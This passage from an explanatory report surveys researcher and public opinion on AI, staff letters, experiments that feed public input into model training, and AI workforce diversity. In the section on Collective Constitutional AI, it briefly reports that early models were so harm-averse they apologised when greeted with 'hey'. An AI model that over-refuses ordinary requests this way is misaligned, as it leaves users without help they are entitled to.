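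Hickok and Rotenberg think the secrecy helped to prevent AI legislation, because the press and the public did not understand the proposals or why they were needed. That is hard to establish, since Congress also held open hearings on AI that year, including one at which Hickok testified, and they produced no general AI law either. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Closed meetings have some advantages, since a senator can admit ignorance and an employee can describe a danger without publicly naming her company. The stronger objection to them is that nobody outside could check what senators heard.

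The question will come up again in January. On 1 December, Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Lau and colleagues report that Schumer has not said whether he supports one, and that some incoming House committee leaders oppose a special AI panel because it would take over part of their work. But Democrats and their allies plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. If they do so in open session, an engineer testifying under subpoena could publicly disclose information that no current US whistleblower law clearly allows her to give a journalist.

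## What surveys say engineers and the public want

A senator who hears one engineer testify about a danger cannot tell how many of the engineer's colleagues agree, but a survey of a fair sample of them can show this. The best-known surveys of AI researchers contact people who publish at academic conferences, most of whom do not work at a frontier developer. These surveys also predate the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. Polls of the American public are newer and cover a better-defined group.

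### Researchers on risk and speed

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. More than half put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5% or higher, although most thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. When asked which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35% chose a slower pace than the current one, 27% the current pace and 38% a faster one. Only about 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and those with strong views may have been more likely to respond.

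The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. Of the respondents, 70% opposed pausing research aimed at general AI until there was a way to control such systems fully, but 82% thought that general AI should be publicly owned even if a private company developed it. Public ownership would give citizens more power than any developer has offered them, though it would not by itself involve them in design.

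*Measuring the Machine* (2026) cites a 2022 survey of 327 members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, in which 36% thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe on the level of nuclear war. That result is hard to compare with the 5% figure because "plausibly" doesn't specify a probability. A researcher might call such a catastrophe plausible whether they put the chance at 1% or 50%.

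### Military work, and what engineers feel able to do

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 survey of 524 machine learning researchers. Most opposed colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons, but opposition to other military uses, particularly logistics, was much lower. If Google's staff share these views, a letter against weapons would have more support than the April 2026 letter against all classified work. The survey predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which may have changed how some researchers see defence work, so it is a weak guide to current opinion.

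For *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21, on five continents, about what happens after an engineer has an ethical concern. The engineers chose which concerns to describe. These ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist, and included military work, surveillance and advertising. Many engineers could identify a problem but lacked the power to fix it, because they feared for their livelihoods or the company had no incentive to change. Widder and colleagues conclude that training engineers to spot ethical problems is not enough, and that engineers need collective power to resolve them. The sample was too small and varied to show how common each obstacle is.

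A 2019 British survey by the think tank Doteveryone gives a rough idea of how often AI workers leave over concerns about harm. It found that 59% of them had seen decisions about a technology that they thought could harm people or society. Of those, 27% had left their company as a result, which is 16% of all the AI workers surveyed. Most of the workers who saw a problem therefore stayed, but the survey does not show whether they objected first.

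### What the public wants

The two main American polls of 2026 came from the Pew Research Center and AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research institute NORC. The Indian Express' *AI optimism fades among youth, new research reveals* (2026) summarises the Pew results, and Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) presents the AP-NORC results. The table adds three earlier polls, one from Gallup and two that cover other countries.

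| Poll | Sample | Question, in short | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2026 | 3,488 US adults | Does more AI in daily life make you more excited or more concerned? | 52% more concerned; about 10% more excited |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 US adults | Is AI in the US developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast; 27% about right; 8% too slowly |
| Gallup, April–May 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it quickly even with fewer rules? | 80% keep the rules; 9% go quickly |
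| Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing Institutes, late 2024 | 3,513 UK residents | How important is it that government or regulators can stop a seriously harmful AI product? | 88% important |
| Pew, spring 2025 | Adults in 25 countries | The same question as in June 2026 | More concerned: 50% in the US and Italy, 16% in South Korea |

The AP-NORC question is easy to agree with because it mentions no cost. Gallup's question mentioned a cost, slower development, and four in five still preferred the rules. Neither question mentioned competition with China, the reason politicians most often give for speed. When AP-NORC asked separately about priorities, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China, according to the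 Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

Labow reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans think AI is moving "too quickly". On political leadership, 39% of people said they trusted neither party on AI, and only 31% approved of how Trump was handling it. In a Pew survey of August 2024, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly.

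Not all countries share American attitudes to AI. In Pew's 2025 survey, 89% of Indians trusted their own government to regulate AI effectively, against 44% of Americans. Rich democracies also differ from one another, as the low South Korean figure shows. A 2023 study of 122 Germans, described in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), found that they saw cybersecurity as the most critical risk and thought threats to careers unlikely. The sample is too small to represent Germany, but the second finding contrasts with Pew's 2026 survey, in which 71% of American adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades.

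### Two questions from the same broadcaster

In NBC's November 2026 exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial (23%) or major (33%) factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. When NBC asked voters in October to name the most important issue facing the country, only 3% chose AI data centres, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

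Both results can be right, because only the October poll made people choose a single issue. If the two groups of voters thought alike, at least 20 of the 23 percentage points for "crucial" came from people who would have put another issue first. Reason adds that concerns about data centres and the cost of living overlap, since voters' main objection to data centres was that they might raise electricity prices, and the cost of living was the most common choice in the October poll. Some voters who were angry about data centres may therefore have chosen the cost of living.

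The timing and the people interviewed also differed, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. Grace and colleagues' survey of researchers isolates the effect of wording better, because it assigned different questions at random. One group estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, yet the combined forecasts gave an even chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116, 69 years later. If wording can change experts' forecasts that much, legislators should be slow to base a law on one survey question.

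Reports of the exit poll differ on what the question asked about. Crowell & Moring and Lau and colleagues say "AI and data centers", while Reason says "AI data centers". A voter who feared losing her job to a chatbot but had no view on data centres could say yes to the first version but would have less reason to say yes to the second. We also can't tell from the answer "major factor" which way the issue influenced her vote, although 76% of voters in the same poll opposed a new data centre in their community.

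Exit polls also cover only people who vote. ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) reports a national voter poll of about 79,500 respondents, of whom 11% were under 30 and 70% were 45 or older. People under 30 make up about a fifth of American adults. It is hard to tell which way this skews the result, because AP-NORC found more worry about AI's speed among people under 30 than among those over 60, but in Pew's survey people over 65 were the most concerned.

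### Where the two groups agree and differ

In 2024, Pew asked 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions, and published the results in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The experts were US residents who had been authors or speakers at AI conferences.

| View | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
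| Extremely or very concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Extremely or very concerned about bias | 55% | 55% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 55% | 57% |
| Worry more that regulation will not go far enough than that it will go too far | 58% | 56% |

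Experts and the public disagree about whether AI will turn out well but agree that companies need oversight. Among the experts, 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence in companies, compared with 39% of those in the private sector. Company employees may know more about their employers' precautions, or may find it uncomfortable to doubt them.

Researchers and the public disagree most about the risk to jobs. Losing a job is an immediate personal threat to most workers, but researchers with scarce skills have less to fear. Researchers worry more about what people might do with AI. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a larger share than for any other scenario listed.

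The public and the scientific society's respondents may differ more over what to do about loss of control than over how much they fear it. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, polled 2,000 US adults and reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. 70% of the society's respondents rejected a similar proposition. The comparison is rough because the institute has a position to promote, and "superhuman AI" may sound more alarming than "general AI".

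*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked researchers and the public the same questions about AI systems that could have feelings or experiences. On a scale from −2 (disagree) to 2 (agree), the public leaned slightly towards governments discouraging such systems (average 0.30), while researchers leaned against it (−0.53). Neither group wanted governments to encourage them, but researchers wanted developers to introduce safeguards now (0.79). Researchers seem to prefer precautions during development to governments discouraging it, which fits their answers about general AI.

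### How much people care, and whether they will act

Opinion polls measure agreement, which takes almost no effort to express. If AP-NORC's 64% holds for all of the roughly 270 million American adults, more than 170 million think AI is developing too fast. About 120 people came to the two protests on the day Anthropic listed its shares. Few people who hold a view will ever demonstrate for it, but the comparison shows that a poll percentage is a poor guide to how much effort people will make for their views.

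Voting is an easier test, and its results were mixed. TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), written by the researchers who ran the poll it describes, reports that 65% of 1,000 US adults surveyed in August opposed data centres in their communities. Opponents were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographics. But a single survey cannot show whether opposition to data centres moved people towards Democrats or whether voters who already disliked Trump turned against data centres because he praised them. Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who did not, and suggests that the issue no longer set candidates apart because those of both parties had turned against data centres by then.

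A poll result may also not show people's reasons. When TPM's researchers asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Only 13% expressed a general distrust of AI and its industry. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), which reports an exit poll, found that voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed data centres near them. Both findings can be true, because someone can distrust AI and still give water supplies as the reason for voting no. But a campaigner who cited the 65% as support for pausing frontier training would be claiming much more than the poll measured.

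Most respondents have also had only seconds to consider the question, a weakness that deliberative forums try to correct.

### How far a letter speaks for the staff

People choose whether to sign a letter, so a signature count is not comparable to a poll result. *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatures on 28 July 2026, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 190,000 employees, so the Google signatories were roughly 0.1% of its workforce.

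The letter shows only that at least 191 people at Google were willing to sign it, by name or anonymously. The other 99.9% of staff did not necessarily disagree, because the number of signatures depends on both how many people agree and how many of those decide to sign. There would be about 190 signatures if one in ten of Alphabet's staff (19,000 people) agreed and 1% of them signed, or if one in 500 (380 people) agreed and half of them signed.

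The share also depends on which employees are counted. Most of Alphabet's employees do not work on frontier models. If 7,000 of them did, and all 191 signatories belonged to that group, the share would be 2.7%, or 27 times as high. But the list also includes recruiters, sales staff and a content producer from various companies, so dividing by the number of researchers alone would overstate researchers' support.

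The pressure on staff also differs between companies. Anthropic supplied 47% of the signatures, and its chief executive and several co-founders had signed. Employees there risked little by signing, and those who disagreed may have felt awkward about not signing. Google had dismissed about fifty people over a protest two years earlier. Across all the companies, 267 signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. The gap between 533 and 191 signatures may therefore reflect the risk of signing as much as what staff believed.

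An anonymous survey of 400 randomly chosen Google employees would estimate the share of staff who agreed with the letter to within about five percentage points, provided nearly all 400 replied. This would be a better estimate than the letter gives, and it would need far fewer people. Organisers would first need a complete staff list, which the company has little reason to share.

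## Experiments that put public input into AI models

Polls do not change AI models by themselves. Since 2023, some developers and researchers have gone further by letting members of the public write, vote on or judge the rules and answers that shape a model's behaviour. The most complete of these experiments, Collective Constitutional AI, used public input to train a model and compared that model with an otherwise identical one.

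### How a thousand Americans wrote a constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with Constitutional AI, a method that steers a model by a written list of principles. In 2023, Anthropic's employees wrote that list, drawing on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Anthropic's blog post on the experiment, *Collective Constitutional AI*, acknowledged that this gave developers an "outsized role" in choosing a model's values. Anthropic ran the experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that had been testing ways for the public to shape AI in what it called Alignment Assemblies, according to CIP's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*.

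*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of such an experiment. A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region, though it could not match them by race. The organisers admitted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because in trials without this filter many people were confused and sent in off-topic statements. The filter therefore excluded Americans who had paid no attention to AI.

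Participants used Polis, an open-source website for collecting the views of large groups, under the heading "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" They voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements, and after 30 votes they could add their own. They could not reply to one another. The organisers supplied 21 initial statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

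CIP moderated the statements using criteria set in advance, removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything irrelevant or technically impossible. This left 275 statements, about a quarter of the total. Some of the removals were debatable. One rejected statement proposed keeping AI away from people with a criminal record, which concerns who may use a product rather than how the AI should answer.

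Polis then sorted the voters into two groups with similar voting patterns, of 708 and 386 people before the organisers removed invalid entries. Huang and colleagues scored each statement by its group-aware consensus:

consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

If 86% of each group agrees with a statement, its score is 0.86 × 0.86, or 0.74. If 95% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one agree with another statement, overall support is also 86%, but the score is only 0.67. The cut-off turned out to be 0.723, so only the first statement would have qualified. A statement could pass only if at least 72% of each group agreed with it.

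The legal paper *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) sees the experiment as pointing towards more democratic AI training, but objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly answers this objection, since a large group could not outvote a smaller one that disagreed. But it protects only groups that Polis detects from their votes. If blind users were spread across both groups, they could all reject a statement without lowering its score much.

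The researchers accepted the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95, to match the number of separate ideas in Anthropic's constitution, because they did not want to risk training on a very different list. This cut-off had no democratic basis. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

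About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. The statements that failed for lack of agreement between the groups included one putting the common good above individual rights and another putting individual liberty above collective welfare, so the constitution gave no guidance on which should come first. Huang and colleagues found low polarisation overall and took it as a sign that public input could cross party lines, but they accepted that people may agree on a broad principle and disagree about how to apply it.

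### Comparing the two models

The researchers trained one small model on the public constitution and one on Anthropic's. In Constitutional AI, the model writes two answers to a prompt, and another model picks the answer that better fits a given principle. This second model replaces the contract workers used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the rest of the training is similar.

Both models had the same training data, settings, prompts and random seeds, so any difference between them should come from the constitution. This makes the constitution's effect much easier to isolate than the effect of any of the protests.

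| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU), correct answers | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), correct answers | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people (Elo points) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people (Elo points) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Elo is the rating system used in chess, and a lead of 22 points means winning about 53 comparisons in 100. Huang and colleagues call the gap in harmlessness only just statistically significant, whereas the earlier blog post reported no significant difference. Either way, public input barely reduced the model's capability.

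The clearest difference was in bias. The researchers tested for this with BBQ, a set of questions that cannot be answered from the information given, such as which of two people of different ages forgot an appointment. A biased model guesses in line with a stereotype. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias in all nine categories, including age, race and disability. The blog post called the difference "clear but small", though it was notably larger for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility.

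When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer. The public had asked for impartiality, and its model was more likely to decline to give an opinion on survey questions about politics. As a result, its answers resembled those of both conservative and liberal Americans slightly less than the other model's did.

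None of these tests measured whether the model followed its constitution, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write constitutional principles, noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely these models follow a specific constitution. It found that people preferred principles that describe good behaviour, but trained models followed prohibitions more reliably. If that holds generally, the positive wording that people preferred may be harder for a model to learn.

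Anthropic itself reported other problems. Its staff chose the training prompts before the public had written its principles, so some principles may never have affected training. Early versions of the models were so cautious about harm that they answered "hey" with an apology. The staff doubted that they could have trained the models without close help from the people who invented the method. An outside group repeating the experiment on a frontier model would therefore depend on the developer's cooperation.

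Anthropic adopted one principle from the public's constitution when it released Claude 3 in March 2024, according to its paper *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), but it did not put the full constitution into a product. Under the adopted principle, the model should be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Most of Claude 3's other principles were ones the company had published in May 2023, before the experiment.

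In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list with a much longer constitution, which it treats as "the final authority" on how it wants Claude to behave. The company consulted outside experts in fields such as law, philosophy and theology while writing it, but did not hold another public vote.

### OpenAI's grants and its Model Spec

OpenAI began by funding experiments by outside teams. In May 2023 it announced grants for democratic methods of deciding what rules AI should follow, and it chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants (OpenAI, *Democratic inputs to AI grant program*, 2024). Each team received $100,000. One of them brought together vTaiwan, a Taiwanese forum for public consultation, and Chatham House, a British policy institute.

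According to Maginative's *OpenAI Believes the Public Should Have A Say*, the teams found that public opinion on AI changed often, so a single consultation soon goes out of date. Their samples also tended to over-represent people who were optimistic about AI, and it was hard to bring polarised groups to agreement. In January 2024 OpenAI set up a "Collective Alignment" team to continue the work (Reuters' *OpenAI team to focus on democratic processes for artificial intelligence software* (2024)).

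One approach to these problems separates aims from methods. In *Chain of Alignment* (2024), members of the public agreed on what a chatbot should achieve in conversations about mental health, and mental health experts then wrote the rules for achieving it. An estimated 96% of Americans supported the public's aims. Support that broad probably means the aims were general, which left many of the difficult choices to the experts. That may be appropriate for conversations about suicide, where a well-meant rule can do harm.

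OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. A revision in February 2025 drew on pilot studies with about 1,000 people (OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025)). OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger exercise that August, with about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English.

OpenAI showed each participant between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, with four possible answers to each. Without reading the Model Spec, participants ranked the answers and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. If OpenAI measured agreement by comparing pairs of answers, random guessing would have scored 50%. The disagreements were mostly over political content, sexual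 or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, an AI model looked for patterns, drafted new rules and checked whether they would bring the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the rules. The researcher noticed that people wanted the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed, but reading by hand is not feasible for hundreds of thousands of rankings.

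The proposals then went to OpenAI's internal reviewers, who made the final decisions. According to *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a page by OwnYourAI, a company that sells AI services, OpenAI adopted new wording on political content, refused to allow political content tailored to particular audiences, and put off a decision on erotica. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) also identifies the political wording as the main change.

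OpenAI had a reasonable argument for rejecting some requested changes. Participants judged one conversation at a time, and a rule that looks harmless in one conversation might allow manipulation on a large scale. But OpenAI could have explained that risk to the participants and asked them again. It also did not show them its final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised their views in them. OpenAI said it was less likely to accept changes to its highest-level rules, which users and business customers cannot override.

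### The Stanford and Meta community forums

Meta hired Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab to run its forums. The lab uses a method called deliberative polling, in which a representative sample of people answers a set of questions, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts, then answers the same questions again. The change in their answers shows how opinion shifts when people have had time to think. A control group answers both times without deliberating, which shows how much opinion would have changed anyway.

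At a forum in October 2023, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how AI chatbots should behave. They answered two questionnaires, and the share who thought that AI had a positive effect rose from the first to the second. By the end, most participants accepted that chatbots could use past conversations to improve their answers and could behave like humans, provided that users knew about both. At a second forum in 2024, participants from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed AI agents. They supported agents that remember users and adapt to local culture, as long as users kept control.

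These results suited Meta, whose business depends on chatbots that people like to talk to. This does not prove bias, because Stanford had the material reviewed for balance and the participants attached conditions. But Meta chose the subject, and the forums focused more on what terms it should build human-like chatbots under than on whether it should.

Meta could also follow other rules in practice. In August 2025 a leaked internal document showed that the company had allowed its chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta said the passage was a mistake and removed it. Neither forum had approved such a rule or had any way to find out about it.

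In 2025 Stanford began a forum on AI agents with several companies, including Meta, Cohere, Oracle and PayPal. Involving several companies reduces any one company's control over the questions. It could also help with the collective action problem, because a safeguard that the public asks of every participating company puts none of them at a competitive disadvantage to the others.

### PRISM and the choice of raters

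All of these methods depend on whom the organisers ask. PRISM, a dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, shows how much this matters. The researchers recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and let them talk to 21 language models. Participants could start their own conversations, including on controversial subjects, and rated the models' answers on a scale from 1 to 100. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations, each linked to a profile of the participant.

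People in different places talked about different things and preferred different models. Some models rose or fell several places in the ranking when the researchers counted only the raters from one region. An invented example shows how this can change which model a company releases. Suppose two groups of users rate two models:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average if 80% of raters are from group 1 | Average if the groups are equal |
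|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 50 | 66 | 60 |
| Model B | 60 | 65 | 61 | 62.5 |

Model A wins with one set of raters and model B wins with the other, even though no individual changes their mind. A company that hires most of its raters in one country is making a choice that can affect which model wins, even if unintentionally.

PRISM also raises a problem for a single public constitution. Collective Constitutional AI kept the statements on which both groups of Americans agreed, and a worldwide sample might agree on fewer. Some researchers would therefore record the disagreement instead of averaging it away. Mushkani (2026, *The urban right to AI*) worked for two years with 30 community organisations in Montréal, which defined for themselves what makes a public space inclusive. Their members compared 13,462 images in pairs, and Mushkani used the 37,710 comparisons to adjust a model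 that generates pictures of streets and squares.

Residents then compared images from the adjusted model and the original. They preferred the adjusted model's images 700 times and the original's 300 times, and had no preference 1,100 times, more than half of the total. Mushkani argues that a city should treat the neutral answers as a sign that people need to discuss the matter further, rather than train the model until one side wins.

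### The Habermas Machine

Polis finds statements that people already agree on, while the Habermas Machine tries to write one that they could agree on. Researchers at Google DeepMind described the system in *Science* in October 2024. It is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that public decisions get their legitimacy from fair discussion.

The process starts with each member of a small group writing down their opinion on a question. A language model drafts several statements for the group, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses the predicted rankings to run a simulated election and shows the group the winning statement. Members write criticisms of it, the system produces a revised statement in the same way, and the members judge the revision.

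More than 5,000 people in Britain took part, discussing questions such as whether to lower the voting age. Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants, not professionals, so the result does not show that the machine could replace a trained mediator. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the process, and this effect held in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public. The revised statements gave weight to dissenting criticisms without abandoning the majority's position.

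The system does not check facts or keep a discussion on topic, so a group can agree on a statement that rests on a mistake. The researchers also chose the questions, and no decision depended on the answers. If a developer used such a tool to consult people about its own products, its model would draft the statements of what the public thinks of the company. An outside body would then need to run the tool, or at least check the rejected drafts.

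### Citizens' assemblies and global dialogues

Governments have also asked ordinary people about AI, often choosing participants by lot. In spring 2024 Belgium, which then held the rotating presidency of the EU's Council, convened 60 citizens for three weekends to say what they wanted from AI in Europe. Their recommendations were not binding and came too late to shape the EU's AI Act, whose main terms negotiators had settled in December 2023. The People's Panel on AI, a group of 11 British people, followed the events around the AI safety summit of November 2023 but did not take part in the summit.

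Taiwan went furthest, because the officials who consulted the public could also change the law, which no research team or company panel could do. In March 2024 its digital ministry invited citizens by text message to discuss false information online, including fake advertisements made with AI, and about 450 of them deliberated. That July the legislature passed a law that requires online platforms to verify who pays for advertisements. The government already wanted to act against scams, so the deliberation probably influenced the law's form more than whether it passed.

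CIP now runs Global Dialogues, a repeated survey and online discussion with about 1,000 people in dozens of countries each time. Repeating it lets the organisers see how opinion changes, which addresses the problem that OpenAI's grant teams found. The results give developers evidence, but developers don't have to act on it.

### Who decided, and what changed

The table sets out who controlled each exercise. The grants are missing because OpenAI's ten teams asked different questions.

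| Exercise | Who chose the question | Who had the final word | Change to a shipped product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Anthropic and CIP | Anthropic | One principle in Claude 3 |
| Model Spec exercise, 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI's internal reviewers | New wording in the rules for its models |
| Community forums | Meta, with Stanford | Meta | None clearly traceable to the forums |
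| PRISM | Participants chose their topics | No decision at stake | None |
| Montréal image model | Researcher and community organisations | No decision at stake | None |
| Habermas Machine | Google DeepMind researchers | No decision at stake | None |
| Taiwan's assembly | Digital ministry | Legislature | New duties for online platforms |

In every experiment that concerned a developer's product, the developer set the question and decided what to do with the answer. This is consultation, the fourth rung of Arnstein's ladder, even when the method is sophisticated. Publishing the results makes them slightly harder to ignore. Anthropic released its data and the public constitution, so anyone can see how much of that constitution the company left out. *Co-Producing AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) similarly criticises participation in general because organisers usually consult people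 at a single stage, while experts keep control of defining the problem and governing the system afterwards.

### Risk and pace

Almost all of this input has concerned how a model talks. Rules about that can prevent deaths, for example when they cover weapons or suicide, and the public constitution included principles against violence and injury. But participants were never asked whether to train a more capable model, how long to test it or when to release it. Collective Constitutional AI asked for rules for a chatbot, so if someone had written that Anthropic should slow down, moderators could have removed the statement as irrelevant. Huang and colleagues say that their method does not address organisational or governance decisions, and worry that it could distract from them.

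The nearest exception came in 2023, when CIP worked with OpenAI to ask roughly 1,000 Americans which AI risks mattered most to them. The exercise could influence what a developer tests for, but it gave the public no say over what happens when a model fails a test.

Better rules for conversation would probably not have prevented the July 2026 breach, because the harm came from what the agents did with their tools. Executives decided on the training pauses that followed. A foundation committee can hold back an OpenAI model, but none of its members represents the public as a randomly selected panel would.

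Companies have practical reasons for this division. Asking people to rank chatbot answers reveals no secrets and delays nothing. To judge a release, a panel would need unpublished test results and time to understand them, and its advice could cause the company to lose its lead. A panel could still answer questions that test results cannot settle, such as how much risk to other people a given benefit would justify. Consulting a panel on such questions would take less technical skill than training a model on a constitution, but the developer would have to share information and accept a delay.

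## Who takes part in building AI, and whether it changes the product

Public consultations have so far changed a few lines of the rules that developers write for their models. The people who build the models make most of the other choices, such as which data to collect and which answers to reward. They are mainly company staff and contractors, since industry produced more than 90% of notable AI models in 2025, according to *Research and Development* (2026), a summary from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI.

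### Researchers, company staff and data labellers

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts people outside China who have a visible AI output, such as a paper, a dataset or a new model. In 2025 there were about 220,500 in the United States, 50,500 in India, 48,500 in Germany and 34,400 in Britain. Switzerland and Singapore had the most per capita, about 110 per 100,000 inhabitants, compared with 65 in the United States.

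Leaving out China matters because it accounted for 18% of AI publications in 2024 and 41 of that year's 100 most-cited ones. Many Chinese-trained researchers also work in America. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had come from China and 37% from the United States. According to Stanford HAI, net migration of AI researchers and inventors to the United States fell by about 92% between its 2022 peak and 2025.

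In the countries Stanford HAI covers, women's share of AI researchers runs from 17.5% in Japan to 32% in Saudi Arabia, with 28% in the United States, and in almost every country it has stayed flat since 2010. Among LinkedIn members who listed AI engineering skills, women's share rose from 23.5% in 2018 to 29.4% in 2025, according to the World Economic Forum (2025). These trends can both be real, because far more people list a skill than publish a paper. Women may be entering AI work faster than AI research. Interface's *AI's Missing Link* (2024), which covered nearly 1.6 million AI professionals, found that women made up 22% overall and under 14% of those in senior executive roles.

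Figures for frontier developers are scarcer. *Wired* reported in late 2025 that Google, Meta and Microsoft had stopped publishing data on the diversity of their workforces. The nearest substitute is data on people with the job title "member of technical staff", which is common in AI laboratories. The table combines two reports of the same LinkedIn study, Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026) and Burleigh's *Women only accounted for 26% of hires in jobs with AI skills* (2026).

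| Role | Women's share of new hires, 2025 | Typical advertised pay |
|---|---|---|
| All AI roles | 26% | $177,000 |
| Member of technical staff | 18% | $223,000 |
| Head of AI | 20% | $236,000 |
| Director of AI | 26% | $300,000 |
| Data annotator | About 50% | $51,000 |
| Jobs outside AI | 50% | $80,000 |

The pay column mixes averages and medians, and Burleigh gives about $245,000 for technical staff. She also describes some of the percentages as shares of jobs held, though Axios gives the same 18% as a share of new hires. Women's share seems to depend more on the job than on the employer. CIO Dive reports that it is about ten percentage points lower in AI roles than in other roles, but only about five points lower at AI-focused companies than elsewhere.

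AI researchers tend to have similar training. Among the people Stanford HAI counts, 42% in the United States and 51% in Britain have a PhD. The most common specialisms include software engineering, computer vision and health informatics.

Data annotators, who label examples or rank a model's answers, have the lowest-paid AI job in the table and the only one that men and women enter in about equal numbers. LinkedIn's figures cover American job advertisements, but much of this work happens elsewhere. In January 2023 *Time* reported that workers in Kenya, employed by a contractor, took home less than $2 an hour for labelling violent and sexual text for OpenAI. According to OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, about 40 contractors supplied the human judgements. Of the 19 who answered a survey, roughly a fifth were Filipino, a fifth Bangladeshi and a sixth American. The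 contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, so in the rest the preferred answer depended on which contractor judged them.

### Whether the gap is unfair to staff

People who quote these figures often treat three claims as one: that more diverse teams are fairer to staff, that they make less biased products, and that they lower catastrophic risk. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a company could have good reason to accept one without the others.

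Fairness to staff is the easiest of the three to defend because it does not depend on the product. If a company turns away a capable engineer because she is a woman, it wrongs her even if the model would have been identical. The workforce figures show that women are underrepresented in the best-paid AI jobs, but not why. Fewer women may apply, and bias at earlier stages may have discouraged some from applying.

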